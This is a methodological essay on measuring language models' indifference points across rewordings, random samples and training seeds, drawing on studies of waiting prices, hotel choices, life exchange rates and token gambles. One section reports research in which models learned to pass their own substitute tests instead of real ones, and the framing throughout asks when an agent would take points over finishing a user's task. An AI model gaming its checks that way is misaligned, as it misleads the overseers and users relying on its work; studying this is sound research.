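Neither study measured an indifference point. The robot graders weren't choosing between options. Zhang and colleagues had models weigh risks on a user's behalf and varied the odds, but didn't look for the odds at which the advice switched. Most of the disagreements were moves into or out of "uncertain", and about 0.5% of matched pairs reversed directly between yes and no. An agent that has to choose between the points and the task has no "uncertain" option, so the 34% figure can't predict how often a rewording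 would change its choice.

The ratio from the robot study doesn't apply directly here either, because it compares single answers. Averaging 50 calls would cut the variation between repeats from 0.09 to about 0.013 but would not reduce the differences between paraphrases. Fitting an indifference point to 750 runs already averages out most of the sampling noise, so wording could easily account for nearly all the remaining error.

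Yagubyan's study included a comparison closer to this situation. For ten questions, the two judges gave 20 verdicts under each of two equivalent prompts, and the majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases. Taking a majority removes much of the sampling noise, but chance may still explain some of the five differences where the verdicts were nearly tied.

A narrow confidence interval from repeated runs of one prompt can miss the agent's average indifference point across wordings. Suppose five equally good wordings of the score-or-task offer have true indifference points of 62, 71, 80, 88 and 99, which average 80. An experimenter who uses only the second wording, with 50 runs per offer, might report 71 with a 95% interval of 67.5 to 74.5. That interval is correct for the one prompt but excludes 80, and more runs would only narrow it around 71.

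The remedy starts with using the right unit of analysis, which for Zhang and colleagues was the scenario. They had 3,456 comparisons between the two versions, but these came from only 32 scenarios. They calculated their confidence interval by resampling whole scenarios, which gave a margin of about 2.8 percentage points either side of 34.32%, compared with about 1.6 if they had treated the comparisons as independent. The wider interval allows for a different draw of scenarios, which is one part of what an item seed determines, but not for a different choice of models.

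### Training the model again

Sampling more answers and writing more prompts both test the same trained model. A second model trained with the same recipe could have a different indifference point, but no published study appears to have measured how different. There is some evidence from research on reward hacking and stated preferences.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small Qwen models on coding problems with deliberate loopholes. In one setup, the model could write its own test function and pass that instead of the real tests. They recorded the training step at which at least half the model's attempts exploited the loophole. For each of eight training recipes, they trained ten models with different seeds, then used the median of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average. Two developers who followed one of these recipes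 and stopped at the same step could end up with one model that usually cheats and another that rarely does.

This is evidence about behaviour rather than motive, since the hack may be only an exploit heuristic. But it means a developer can't assume that a recipe that produced a hacking model once will do so on the same schedule again.

Preferences also vary between training seeds, by an amount that depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five training procedures on three models, with three seeds each, and measured the models' agreement with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 and was lowest for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained models on one set of instructions with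 three seeds and tested them for human-like cognitive biases. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but averaging over the seeds usually recovered a consistent pattern.

Results from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 runs of small models, ten at each of five sizes, and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outlier runs. But runs that share a pattern can still differ in their exact numbers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine of these runs on a task involving repeated names, and all nine went through a phase of doing worse than chance. At its lowest point, accuracy was 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another, and changing only the order of the training data moved it from 19.3% to 36.3%. Indifference points could vary between runs in the same way,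 even if every run produced a model that trades points against effort.

Larger models may vary less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training the larger models grew more alike again, while the smallest never did. Repeated training is so expensive that it is hard to check whether this pattern continues up to the largest models. The *Pythia* team (2023), which built a family of open models for research, estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing, and trained one copy of each model instead.

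A released model is one of the models that its training recipe could have produced with different random seeds. Running it many times can measure its indifference point precisely, but every run uses the same weights, so the results don't measure how much that point might vary across training seeds.

Whether the training seed matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to know how its deployed agent responds to an offer of points needs only that agent's indifference point, so the training seed isn't a source of error. But a researcher who claims that a certain kind of training makes models care about scores, and who tested only one trained model, has a sample of one, however many answers that model gave.

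Measuring one model from each of two training recipes may not show whether the recipes differ. Suppose that models from the same recipe have indifference points with a standard deviation of 15. One model from the first recipe measures 80 and one from the second measures 100, each with a standard error of 1.8. The gap of 20 is nearly eight times its standard error of 2.5, so the two models almost certainly differ. But two models from the same recipe would typically differ by that much too, since the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 21. A researcher would have to train about five models with each recipe before a 20-point gap between the averages reached twice its standard error.

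## Rewording the question

An experimenter with only one trained model can still vary the prompt. Measuring stability across rewordings requires prompts that all mean the same thing. Published tests often mix these with prompts that change the offer, and a changed offer may justify a different indifference point.

### What counts as a paraphrase

A strict paraphrase changes the wording of a question but keeps the options, the stakes and the decision-maker the same. The options are the available actions and their consequences, the stakes are how much those consequences matter to whoever bears them, and the decision-maker is whoever makes the choice, for itself or on someone's behalf. An agent that responds only to the content of an offer should have the same indifference point for the original and the paraphrase, and any shift beyond sampling noise is measurement error.

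Replacing "take 60 points and stop" with "finish now with 60 points" meets this definition, and so does listing the task before the points. Adding "the user needs the program tonight" doesn't, because it raises the stakes. Other changes are harder to classify.

Rewording a question from the third person to the first is a paraphrase if only the pronouns change. Changing "decide for the user" to "help me decide" also changes the model's role, from making the final decision for an absent user to giving advice that the user can ignore.

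A translation normally keeps all three elements, but the language can suggest where the user lives, and so how much a sum of money is worth to them. A model that is weak in the language may also misinterpret the offer.

A request to reason before answering changes none of the three, but it gives the model something extra to do, so it is more like a setting, such as the sampling temperature, than a rewording. The experimenter should report it and hold it constant while comparing paraphrases.

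Clarifying an ambiguous offer is the hardest case. "Take 60 points and stop" doesn't say what happens to the user's program. Suppose an agent counts a program that never gets finished as a loss of 30 points and doesn't mind effort. If it assumes somebody else will finish the program, its indifference point is 80. If the experimenter adds that nobody will, the point rises to 110. The experimenter may have meant this all along, but the added sentence is a paraphrase only for a model that had already understood the offer that way, and for this agent it changes the options.

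### The price of a wait

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Mateusz Cedro and colleagues at the University of Antwerp tested ten variations on one offer. The model plays an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. The user has just arrived at an appointment and is offered a partial refund for waiting, which the model must accept or decline. Both the time and the money are the user's, so the model gives up nothing itself and does no work.

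The ladder had 100 offers from €0.10 to €1,000, each about 10% larger than the one before. The researchers put every offer to each model five times at a temperature of 1. They fitted a logistic curve, took its indifference point as the model's price, and estimated the standard error of that price from 2,000 bootstrap samples. Newer models have superseded all six they tested. The table gives the prices, in euros, for a 60-minute wait.

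| Model | Original prompt | First person | Reasoning first | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | below 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 6.14 | 1.72 | above 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 1.51 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 3.23 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 0.55 | 90.32 | above 1,000 | above 1,000 |
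| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 10.50 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

These movements are far larger than the bootstrap errors, which reflect only repeated runs of a single prompt. GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49 in the first person, with errors of only about €0.30 and €0.20, so the drop is roughly eight times its standard error. Mixtral's fall from €7.95 to €0.55 when it reasoned first is also about eight standard errors. Llama's price in English was €0.96, with an error that rounds to zero, but in Chinese its price was at least €1,000.

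The shifts also differ in direction. Putting the offer in the first person lowered the price for GPT-4o, Mixtral and Claude but raised it for Gemini and DeepSeek, so no single correction would work for every model. GPT-4o's price for the same wait was nearly three times DeepSeek's under the original prompt, but with the first-person wording DeepSeek's was almost twice GPT-4o's.

Most of the ten variations are not strict paraphrases, though. The first-person prompt opens with a user asking for help with a decision, which makes the model more of an adviser. Three others set the appointment with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. Mixtral's price rose to €31.98 for the doctor and fell to €2.10 for the lawyer. Waiting an hour for medical care may well be worse than waiting an hour for a haircut, so some change in price could be reasonable.

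The versions that mention the user's gender give better evidence that wording alone affects the price. Claude's price was €8.87 for a female user, €8.57 for a male user and €11.09 in the original prompt, which didn't mention gender. The original price is more than two standard errors above either of the others. Information about gender can't easily explain this, because the user in the original prompt is presumably male or female, and the price should then lie between the other two. The extra word itself probably had an effect.

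Translation shifted the indifference points most. Cedro and colleagues considered whether the models were adjusting for the cost of living but found that the pattern didn't fit that explanation. Their average price across models, €4.56 in English and €335.94 in Chinese, makes the effect look more general than it was. The Chinese average is high because Llama and Mixtral gave prices "above €1,000", which were counted as exactly €1,000. The other four models averaged €4.61 in English and €3.92 in Chinese.

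Llama's price in English appeared stable, at €0.96 in the original prompt, in both versions that mention gender and in all three that name the appointment. On an evenly spaced ladder, the nearest offers are about €0.93 and €1.02, which the prompt writes as "0 euros and 93 cents" and "1 euros and 2 cents". Llama's answers may have depended only on whether the offer included a whole euro. The model also accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, so its price was stable but depended little on the length of the wait.

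Asking for reasoning lowered the price in all six models, though only slightly in Llama and Claude. Without reasoning, several models turned down money for waiting zero minutes, and DeepSeek tended to reject offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. Reasoning weakened or eliminated both oddities, but it made the boundary between accepted and rejected offers noisier. The price with reasoning may better predict how a reasoning agent would act, but it isn't a repeat measurement of the price without reasoning.

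While debugging, the researchers happened to find an offer that Gemini accepted at temperature zero but rejected after they changed a single space in the prompt, the smallest change in the study. A change with no meaning can therefore flip a decision, but this example doesn't show how far such changes move the price, because the offer may have been very close to the indifference point.

### Paying for a hotel room

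*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* includes rewordings that are closer to strict paraphrases. Manon Reusens and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the waiting study, had models choose between hotel rooms for a user. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price (HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night). The researchers randomly paired all 480 possible rooms to make 240 choices and ran the models at temperature zero.

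They then fitted a logistic model in which each feature has a coefficient, written β, and calculated

willingness to pay = −β(feature) / β(price)

This indifference point is the extra price at which the model would be equally likely to choose a room with the feature or the same room without it. The model is again spending a user's money on their comfort.

For the main test, Reusens and colleagues reworded the scenario in three ways and ran each version with the two rooms in both orders, which gave six estimates for each feature. The estimates varied little for Gemini 3.1 Pro and widely for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o in between. All three models now have successors. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026, when it was a preview release.

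Swapping the order of the rooms is a strict paraphrase. The table shows how the swap affected two of the prices in the original wording, along with each model's price coefficient, which measures how strongly the model's choices respond to price.

| Model | Price coefficient | Harbour view, in each order (HK$) | Club access, in each order (HK$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −13.25 | 264 and 241 | 849 and 725 |
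| GPT-4o | −3.12 | 116 and 365 | 1,349 and 1,473 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.17 | 511 and 193 | 1,874 and 1,529 |

The models that responded more strongly to price also had indifference points that were more stable under rewording, as expected if the shift equals the wording effect divided by the slope of the price response. Three models are too few to confirm the pattern, but several other 2026 models also have steep slopes and almost no wording effect.

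Wording is probably not the only reason for the spread in Llama's estimates. Each estimate comes from 240 answers, so a few changed answers can move it. When the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7, Llama again had the widest spread of the three models. When they paired the rooms differently, some of Llama's prices for the view and the floor fell outside their range across rewordings. GPT-4o's price for the view tripled when the rooms swapped places, but in one of the two orders its coefficient for the view was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Separating the effect of wording from noise would require running each wording several times at a temperature above zero.

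The sample of models also makes the method look more reliable than it is. The main results cover only the three models whose choices made enough economic sense to yield a price. The researchers tried four smaller models but left them out because they followed the order of the options too closely or appeared to prefer higher prices.

Stating prices in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars had a modest effect overall, although GPT-4o's price for club access became more extreme. Changing the currency is a paraphrase as long as the amounts are equivalent. The same test would be easy to run on scores, for example by offering 0.6 points out of 1 instead of 60 out of 100.

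Lengthening or shortening the descriptions had much larger effects. When the prompt no longer mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, the price of club access fell by almost half in all three models. Adding famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's price for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

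Reusens and colleagues reasonably treat this as a risk for travel assistants, since a hotel could exploit it by writing a flattering description. But these edits aren't paraphrases, because a traveller could sensibly pay more for a club that serves breakfast than for one that might not. Gemini's near-doubling is therefore compatible with its stability under rewording. The researchers could have tested how much of the effect comes from length alone by adding a sentence with no information about the room's quality.

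### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known dispute over wording concerns trade-offs between human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. Each outcome was a short sentence describing, for example, a certain number of people from one country being saved from terminal illness. They collected ten answers for each order of the two outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number representing how much the model favours it.

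For each group X, they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two groups' utilities are equal. If both groups have the same slope a, then

N_X / N_Y = exp((b_Y − b_X) / a)

An exchange rate between the lives of two groups is another kind of indifference point, with one group's lives as the offer and the other's as the alternative. GPT-4o's rates implied that one Japanese life was worth about 10 American lives, and one atheist life about 10 Christian lives. Calculating the rate involves dividing by the slope b inside an exponential, so a modest change in b can change the rate several times over.

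Mazeika and colleagues tested rewordings of their general preference questions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered punctuation and spelling, replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?", relabelled the options and put the questions after long software engineering logs. Most of these changes are strict paraphrases. The utilities correlated strongly across versions of the questions, and the researchers concluded that the utilities were robust.

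However, a high correlation doesn't guarantee a stable exchange rate. Suppose a model compares saving people from two groups, with numbers from 1 to 1,000 spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and utility rises with the logarithm of the number at the same rate for both groups. If a rewording reduced the exchange rate from 10 to 1.5, the utilities under the two wordings would still have a correlation of about 0.91. The correlation stays high because the model would prefer saving 1,000 people to saving 10 under either wording, and many other comparisons are just as easy. The researchers' wider list of outcomes also included a kayak and an asteroid strike, and adding such items would raise the correlation further.

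This also explains how GPT-4o's utilities could correlate strongly across languages while its price for a one-hour wait doubled in Dutch. A model can rank outcomes in nearly the same order even when its trade-off points change a lot.

### The clarified template

A critic used the published code to rerun some of the exchange-rate experiments, first with the original template and then with a more explicit one. In the original template, one option might be saving 600 Christians and the other saving 500 Muslims. It didn't state what happened to the group the model didn't choose, while the explicit template stated that those people died. With the explicit template, GPT-4o's exchange rates all moved towards 1.

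| Exchange rate | Original template | Explicit template |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

None of the four preferences reversed, so the rewording affected their size more than their direction. The first two figures for the original template are also lower than the published rates of about 10, although the wording was the same. The critic read the probabilities of the two answers directly instead of sampling, but didn't think this mattered much. Mazeika reported nearly identical rates across his team's own runs, so the gap remains unexplained.

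The critic's explanation was that GPT-4o had not interpreted the original question as a choice between lives and may have been judging which news would be better to hear. News that an American has been saved from malaria also implies that an American caught malaria, which is unusual and perhaps a sign of an outbreak. A preference for hearing that a Nigerian has been saved would then be weak evidence of how much the model values either life.

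Mazeika replied that the team wanted the model to compare the states of the world implied by two pieces of news. Telling the model that saving one group meant losing the other would describe different states, so he didn't expect the same utilities. He also argued that the malaria example didn't apply, because people everywhere die of terminal illness. He said that adding the phrase "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the rates, and he thought the phrase already made it fairly clear that only one group would be saved. The critic answered that, if so, it was hard to see why the explicit template made such a difference, and that the published figures seemed to come from a version without the phrase.

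The two also disagreed about trades between lives and money. The experiment included sums of money only as a yardstick. The critic found that GPT-4o mini chose $30 over saving a life 68% of the time with one prompt, but chose the life more than 99.9% of the time under the explicit template. When Mazeika tried the original prompt, the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic tried it again, the probabilities jumped between about 60% for the money and about 90% for the life. This example is weak evidence about wording because the same prompt gave inconsistent answers.

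Whether the explicit template is a paraphrase depends on what the original question meant. If the original was about trading one group's lives for another's, the explicit template is a clearer version of the same question, and the exchange rate is unstable, since it fell from 6.2 to 1.7. If the original was about comparing two pieces of news, the explicit template is a new question and the fall is not an error, but then the original rate doesn't support the claim that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika's defence of the measurement's stability therefore means giving up that claim. Mazeika and colleagues moved the exchange rates to an appendix in the version they presented at NeurIPS in 2025, but they kept the "willing to trade off" wording.

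Testing one explicit template isn't enough to show which account is right. That template also made the prompt longer and mentioned deaths, which might have led GPT-4o to apply a trained principle that all lives count equally. A better test would use several original-style templates and several explicit ones. If the rates agreed within each group but differed between the groups, GPT-4o would be giving consistent answers to two different questions. If the rates also varied widely within each group, the exchange rate would be unstable however one interpreted the question.

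Mazeika conceded that the models do not have a single utility function and said that letting them reason brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. Reasoning also changed the prices in the waiting study. GPT-4o is now old, and current agents usually reason before they act, so the ten-to-one figure is a poor guide to their behaviour.

An offer of points instead of a task has similar gaps. The prompt may not say whether someone else will finish the program, whether the user will find out that the agent stopped, or whether anyone will record the points. If two paraphrases leave these things open, the agent may make different assumptions about them in each. An experimenter can reduce this problem by stating all three in every version and asking the agent, in separate conversations, what it thinks will happen under each option. If its answers agree across the versions but its indifference point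 still moves, the cause is much more likely to be the wording.

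## Why the newest models' points barely move

Rewording a question moved the indifference points of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and other older models a long way. It barely moves those of several models released in 2026, at least when the choice is between a gamble and a sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues, who work with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested this in November 2026. They think the newest models' points are stable because these models calculate the gamble's expected value and act on it.

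### The token gamble

The prompt describes a game in which the model chooses between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of none. The tokens are units in the game with no stated use, and neither option involves any work. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 in steps of one, and each model faced each of the resulting eleven choices 50 times at a temperature of 1.

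Mikaelson and colleagues then varied how they asked. They had the model answer by multiple choice, in free text or in JSON, a structured data format. They put the sure amount first or second, and showed the whole ladder in one prompt or each rung in its own prompt. A set of 37 structural variants changed the form of the prompt, for example by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", putting the options in a table, or writing the instructions in the voice of a lawyer, a drill sergeant or a film noir narrator. Another set of 31 prompts contained the original and 30 versions with something added, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a claim that most people choose the certain amount.

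Most of the structural variants are strict paraphrases, but a few add that the model's goal is to maximise its tokens, which nudges it towards ignoring risk. Some of the added sentences change the stakes, such as one that turns the tokens into computing credits for the model and another that promises a charity donation in proportion to them. A model could reasonably move its indifference point in response to these changes, so a point that stays the same is stronger evidence of stability than if the prompts had only been reworded.

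### Four current models

The figures below show how much each model's indifference point varies, measured in tokens, so a lower number means a steadier model. The row for repeated runs gives a standard deviation, and every other row gives the largest gap between a model's indifference points across different versions of the question.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
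|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural variants (steadiest 80%) | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentences (steadiest 80%) | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole ladder or single rungs | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

The indifference points of Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok barely moved. Opus 5 was by far the least stable of the four, although one passage of the paper describes it as the most stable. Its point differed by about 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the gamble's average payoff, depending on whether it was shown the whole ladder or one rung at a time.

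Even that is small compared with the older results, in which a first-person wording halved the payment GPT-4o required to wait an hour. But the token test left far less room for an indifference point to move, since its ladder only runs from 5 to 15, while the offers for waiting ran from ten cents to €1,000.

The two rows marked "steadiest 80%" also need careful reading, because they leave out the variants that disagreed most with the rest. As many as seven structural variants and six added sentences could have moved GPT-5.6 Sol's point by any amount, and its values in those rows would still be zero. The experiment also covered only four frontier models. The same project tested Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in other experiments, where they often switched gradually, which usually makes a point more sensitive to wording.

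### Why 9.5 tokens counts as neutral

A risk-neutral chooser values a gamble at its average payoff, which here is 10 tokens. It gambles when the sure amount is 9, takes the sure amount when it is 11, and is indifferent at 10. If it always takes the sure tokens at 10, its answers switch between sure amounts of 9 and 10, and the fitted curve puts the indifference point halfway, at 9.5. If it always gambled at 10, the point would be 10.5, although the chooser would be just as risk-neutral.

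The ladder is too coarse to distinguish a neutral model from a slightly cautious one. A model that values the gamble at 9.3 tokens turns down 9 and accepts 10, just as a neutral model does. In a related experiment with the same gamble, several models had an indifference point of 9.50 with a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which covers nearly the whole gap between 9 and 10. Mikaelson and colleagues call 9.49 perfect risk neutrality when they discuss the token gamble, but elsewhere describe the same position as just below neutral.

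The zeros in the table have the same limit, since they mean only that the switch stayed between the same two rungs. Still, if the answers were unanimous on both sides of the switch, the curve would be so steep that a wording effect of 0.6 logits could move the indifference point by only about a tenth of a token.

### Fifteen OpenAI models

To see how stability had changed over time, Mikaelson and colleagues ran the token gamble on fifteen OpenAI models, three sizes from each of five generations between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6. These models had no hidden reasoning. The researchers varied the answer format, the order of the options, how the ladder was presented and whether the prompt asked the model to explain its thinking before choosing.

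Indifference points varied less with almost every new generation of models, both between repeated runs and between versions of the question. Within each generation, larger models' points varied less than smaller ones'. The exceptions all involve the two smaller sizes around GPT-5.4, and the researchers have no explanation for them.

The points also converged on 9.5. Among the full-size models, the point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models' points changed less steadily. The middle size's point rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in the next, while the smallest size's point fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of 9.5.

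### Stability from arithmetic

Mikaelson and colleagues think these two trends have one cause. A model that responds to its overall impression of a gamble may answer differently when the wording makes the risk more vivid. A model that calculates 0.5 × 20 = 10 and compares the result with the offer should give the same answer in any wording, if it reads the numbers correctly. The calculation also makes the choice curve steep, because offers of 9 and 11 fall clearly on either side of 10.

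Nearly everything about OpenAI's models changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, so two trends that rise together are weak evidence of a common cause. Comparisons within a single model are more useful. The older models came closer to neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning first or when the prompt showed the whole ladder at once. Both conditions make it easier to work out the expected value and compare it with the offers.

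Models could also produce the whole-ladder result by switching halfway down the list. The offers run from 5 to 15, so a model that does this will switch near 10 without calculating anything. In their other experiments, the researchers showed offers one at a time, partly to stop models from using the range as a reference. Switching halfway doesn't account for the effect of explaining first.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) provides independent support. It gave 20 models three pairs of gambles and compared their choices with those of an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for the conversational models from the same companies. The reasoning models also hardly responded to the order of the gambles or to whether the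 prompt described gains or losses, while the conversational models responded strongly to both.

Ge and colleagues narrowed down the cause by comparing open models that share a starting point. Versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like the payoff maximiser, while ordinary chat versions did not. This would be expected if stability comes from calculation, but the experiment used only three pairs of gambles and had no ladder from which to estimate an indifference point.

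They also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so the models had to infer the odds. All the leading models then behaved less like a payoff maximiser. The shift was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones, and most of the open models shifted sharply even if they had reasoning training. Some of this shift could be correct, because a short run of payoffs may not match the underlying odds exactly. But it suggests that the newest models' stability depends partly on the prompt stating the odds directly.

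The evidence from models that can't calculate before answering is harder to interpret. The twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which had to answer with a single token, were all risk-averse and sensitive to presentation. That fits the explanation, but the prompts stated each portfolio's expected return, so a model could have maximised expected value by picking the larger number. The models still gave up return for safety, perhaps because questions about investment call for caution. Reasoning also doesn't always make a model more stable, since it increased position bias in the four small models that used it.

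### Knowing the expected value and acting on it

Older models could usually do the arithmetic too. Mikaelson and colleagues paired each of seven recent models with a predecessor from the same family and gave them more realistic choices about medicine, farming, investment and AI systems. They collected all 13,538 answers in which a model picked the option with the lower expected value, and had two other language models classify the reasons given.

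All but three models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers. GPT-5.6 did so in 62%, GPT-4o in 52% and Llama 3.3 in 31%. Miscalculation explained at most 5% of the departures from expected value for any model outside the GLM family, where it reached 11%. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often calculated the expected value and then departed from it because of the story. Among the GPT answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

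Realistic details moved the indifference point much less in the newer Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models than in their predecessors. The newer models seem to stick more firmly to the sum once they have it. Their written reasons match this behaviour, though such reasons may not be what drove the choices.

But the newest models don't always follow expected value. In another experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, and the expected value ranged from $10 to $10 million. The arithmetic is the same at every scale, and the prompt included the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the expected value. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from about 5% below to about 15% below, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% below to 24% below. Two weaker models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick,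 stayed within 4% of expected value at every scale.

A model that only calculated expected value would treat all these gambles alike. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore say that near-perfect stability on the token gamble is not enough to show that a model maximises expected value in general.

The realistic question most likely to make models cautious was about a teachers' pension fund. One investment gives a guaranteed annual return for ten years, and the other returns either 12% or 2%, with equal chances. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were close to neutral on the other realistic questions, would accept a guaranteed return more than a fifth below the 7% average. Several models that were consistent elsewhere were erratic here, sometimes taking the guaranteed return less often when it was higher. Some answers used a different calculation, such as the fund's expected value after ten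 years of compounding.

### One rule or several

A model's indifference point could also stay stable because the model follows a rule other than maximising expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues compared two kinds of realistic scenario in which models were about equally far from expected value. In the threshold scenarios, the gamble's low outcome triggers a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. In the others, the low outcome is just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and the model has to judge how bad that is.

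Changes to the prompt moved the indifference point by 0.01 to 0.06 of the ladder's width in three threshold scenarios, and by 0.15 to 0.24 in three scenarios without a stated consequence. On the token ladder, that would be 0.1 to 0.6 tokens and 1.5 to 2.4 tokens, respectively.

The researchers tentatively suggest that a model gives stable answers when the scenario lets it follow a single rule, such as "Never risk closing the bridge", which gives the same answer in any wording. When the prompt doesn't settle whether to maximise the quantity or to be careful with it, the model has to make that choice anew in each run, and a small change of wording can change the result.

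Opus 5's answers to the pension question are an example of deciding afresh. Offered a certain return of 5%, it accepted in one run because pension obligations are fixed and a shortfall would hurt people who can't absorb it. In another run, it calculated the same ten-year values but took the gamble, arguing that a certain 5% would lock in a shortfall.

An emotional instruction can also replace one predictable rule with another. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply between a gamble and a sure amount when the two had equal expected value, as long as it could reason first. When the prompt told it to simulate fear, it almost never gambled at any odds they tried, so its choices no longer depended on expected value.

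Mikaelson and colleagues' evidence for the single-rule theory is thin, and simpler explanations fit it. In some of the unstable scenarios, most of the movement came from adding "your goal is to maximize X" to the prompt. This addition tells the model which rule to use, so it is closer to answering an open question than to rewording one. Stating a disaster in the scenario may also make the choice curve steeper, and rewording moves the indifference point less when the curve is steep, whatever rule the model follows. And if a rule leads a model to take the sure option on every rung, its indifference point is at the end of the ladder and can't move further in that direction.

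A separate experiment offers inconclusive support for the same conclusion. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 285 scenes for *When Protection Overrides Consequences* in which a person or animal in little danger competes for attention with an object about to be damaged. In one, a girl plays in ankle-deep seawater while a camera lies submerged nearby, and a robot must choose which to deal with first. The robot would choose the camera if it compared the damage, but the girl if it followed the rule "people before property".

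Li and colleagues asked for four answers to every scene. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choice all four times in 92% of scenes, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65% and GLM 5.3 Flash in 62%. In control scenes without the conflict, the same models were consistent in 90% to 100% of cases, although each set of controls had only ten scenes. In four models, inserting the rule about people and animals into the reasoning raised the share of choices for the living subject by 19 to 38 percentage points. Reminders of the physical facts changed that share by about 5 points at most.

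Repeated answers agree less when two considerations conflict, and a stated rule can settle the conflict. But any chooser with some randomness is less consistent when the options are closely matched, whether or not it follows rules.

### The score-or-task offer again

If the prompt states the coding agent's 80% chance of success, an agent that only does the arithmetic and one that maximises its score will both have an indifference point of 80, in any wording and with the options in either order. (With offers 10 points apart, the fitted point would be 75 or 85, depending on what the agent does when offered exactly 80.) Changing the odds or the prize wouldn't tell the two agents apart, because both indifference points would move to the new product of probability and prize.

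The agent also needs the 80% to do the arithmetic. If the prompt doesn't state it, the agent has to estimate its own chances, and models tend to be too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts for coding tasks. Each contract paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but every model overestimated its chances and remained overconfident after seeing itself fail. The tests included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, and the researchers turned off hidden reasoning for this experiment.

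An agent that succeeds 80% of the time but expects to succeed 90% of the time would accept no fewer than 90 points. An experimenter might mistake the extra 10 points of overconfidence for concern for the user. On longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, so an offer made halfway through might have to be larger than one made at the start.

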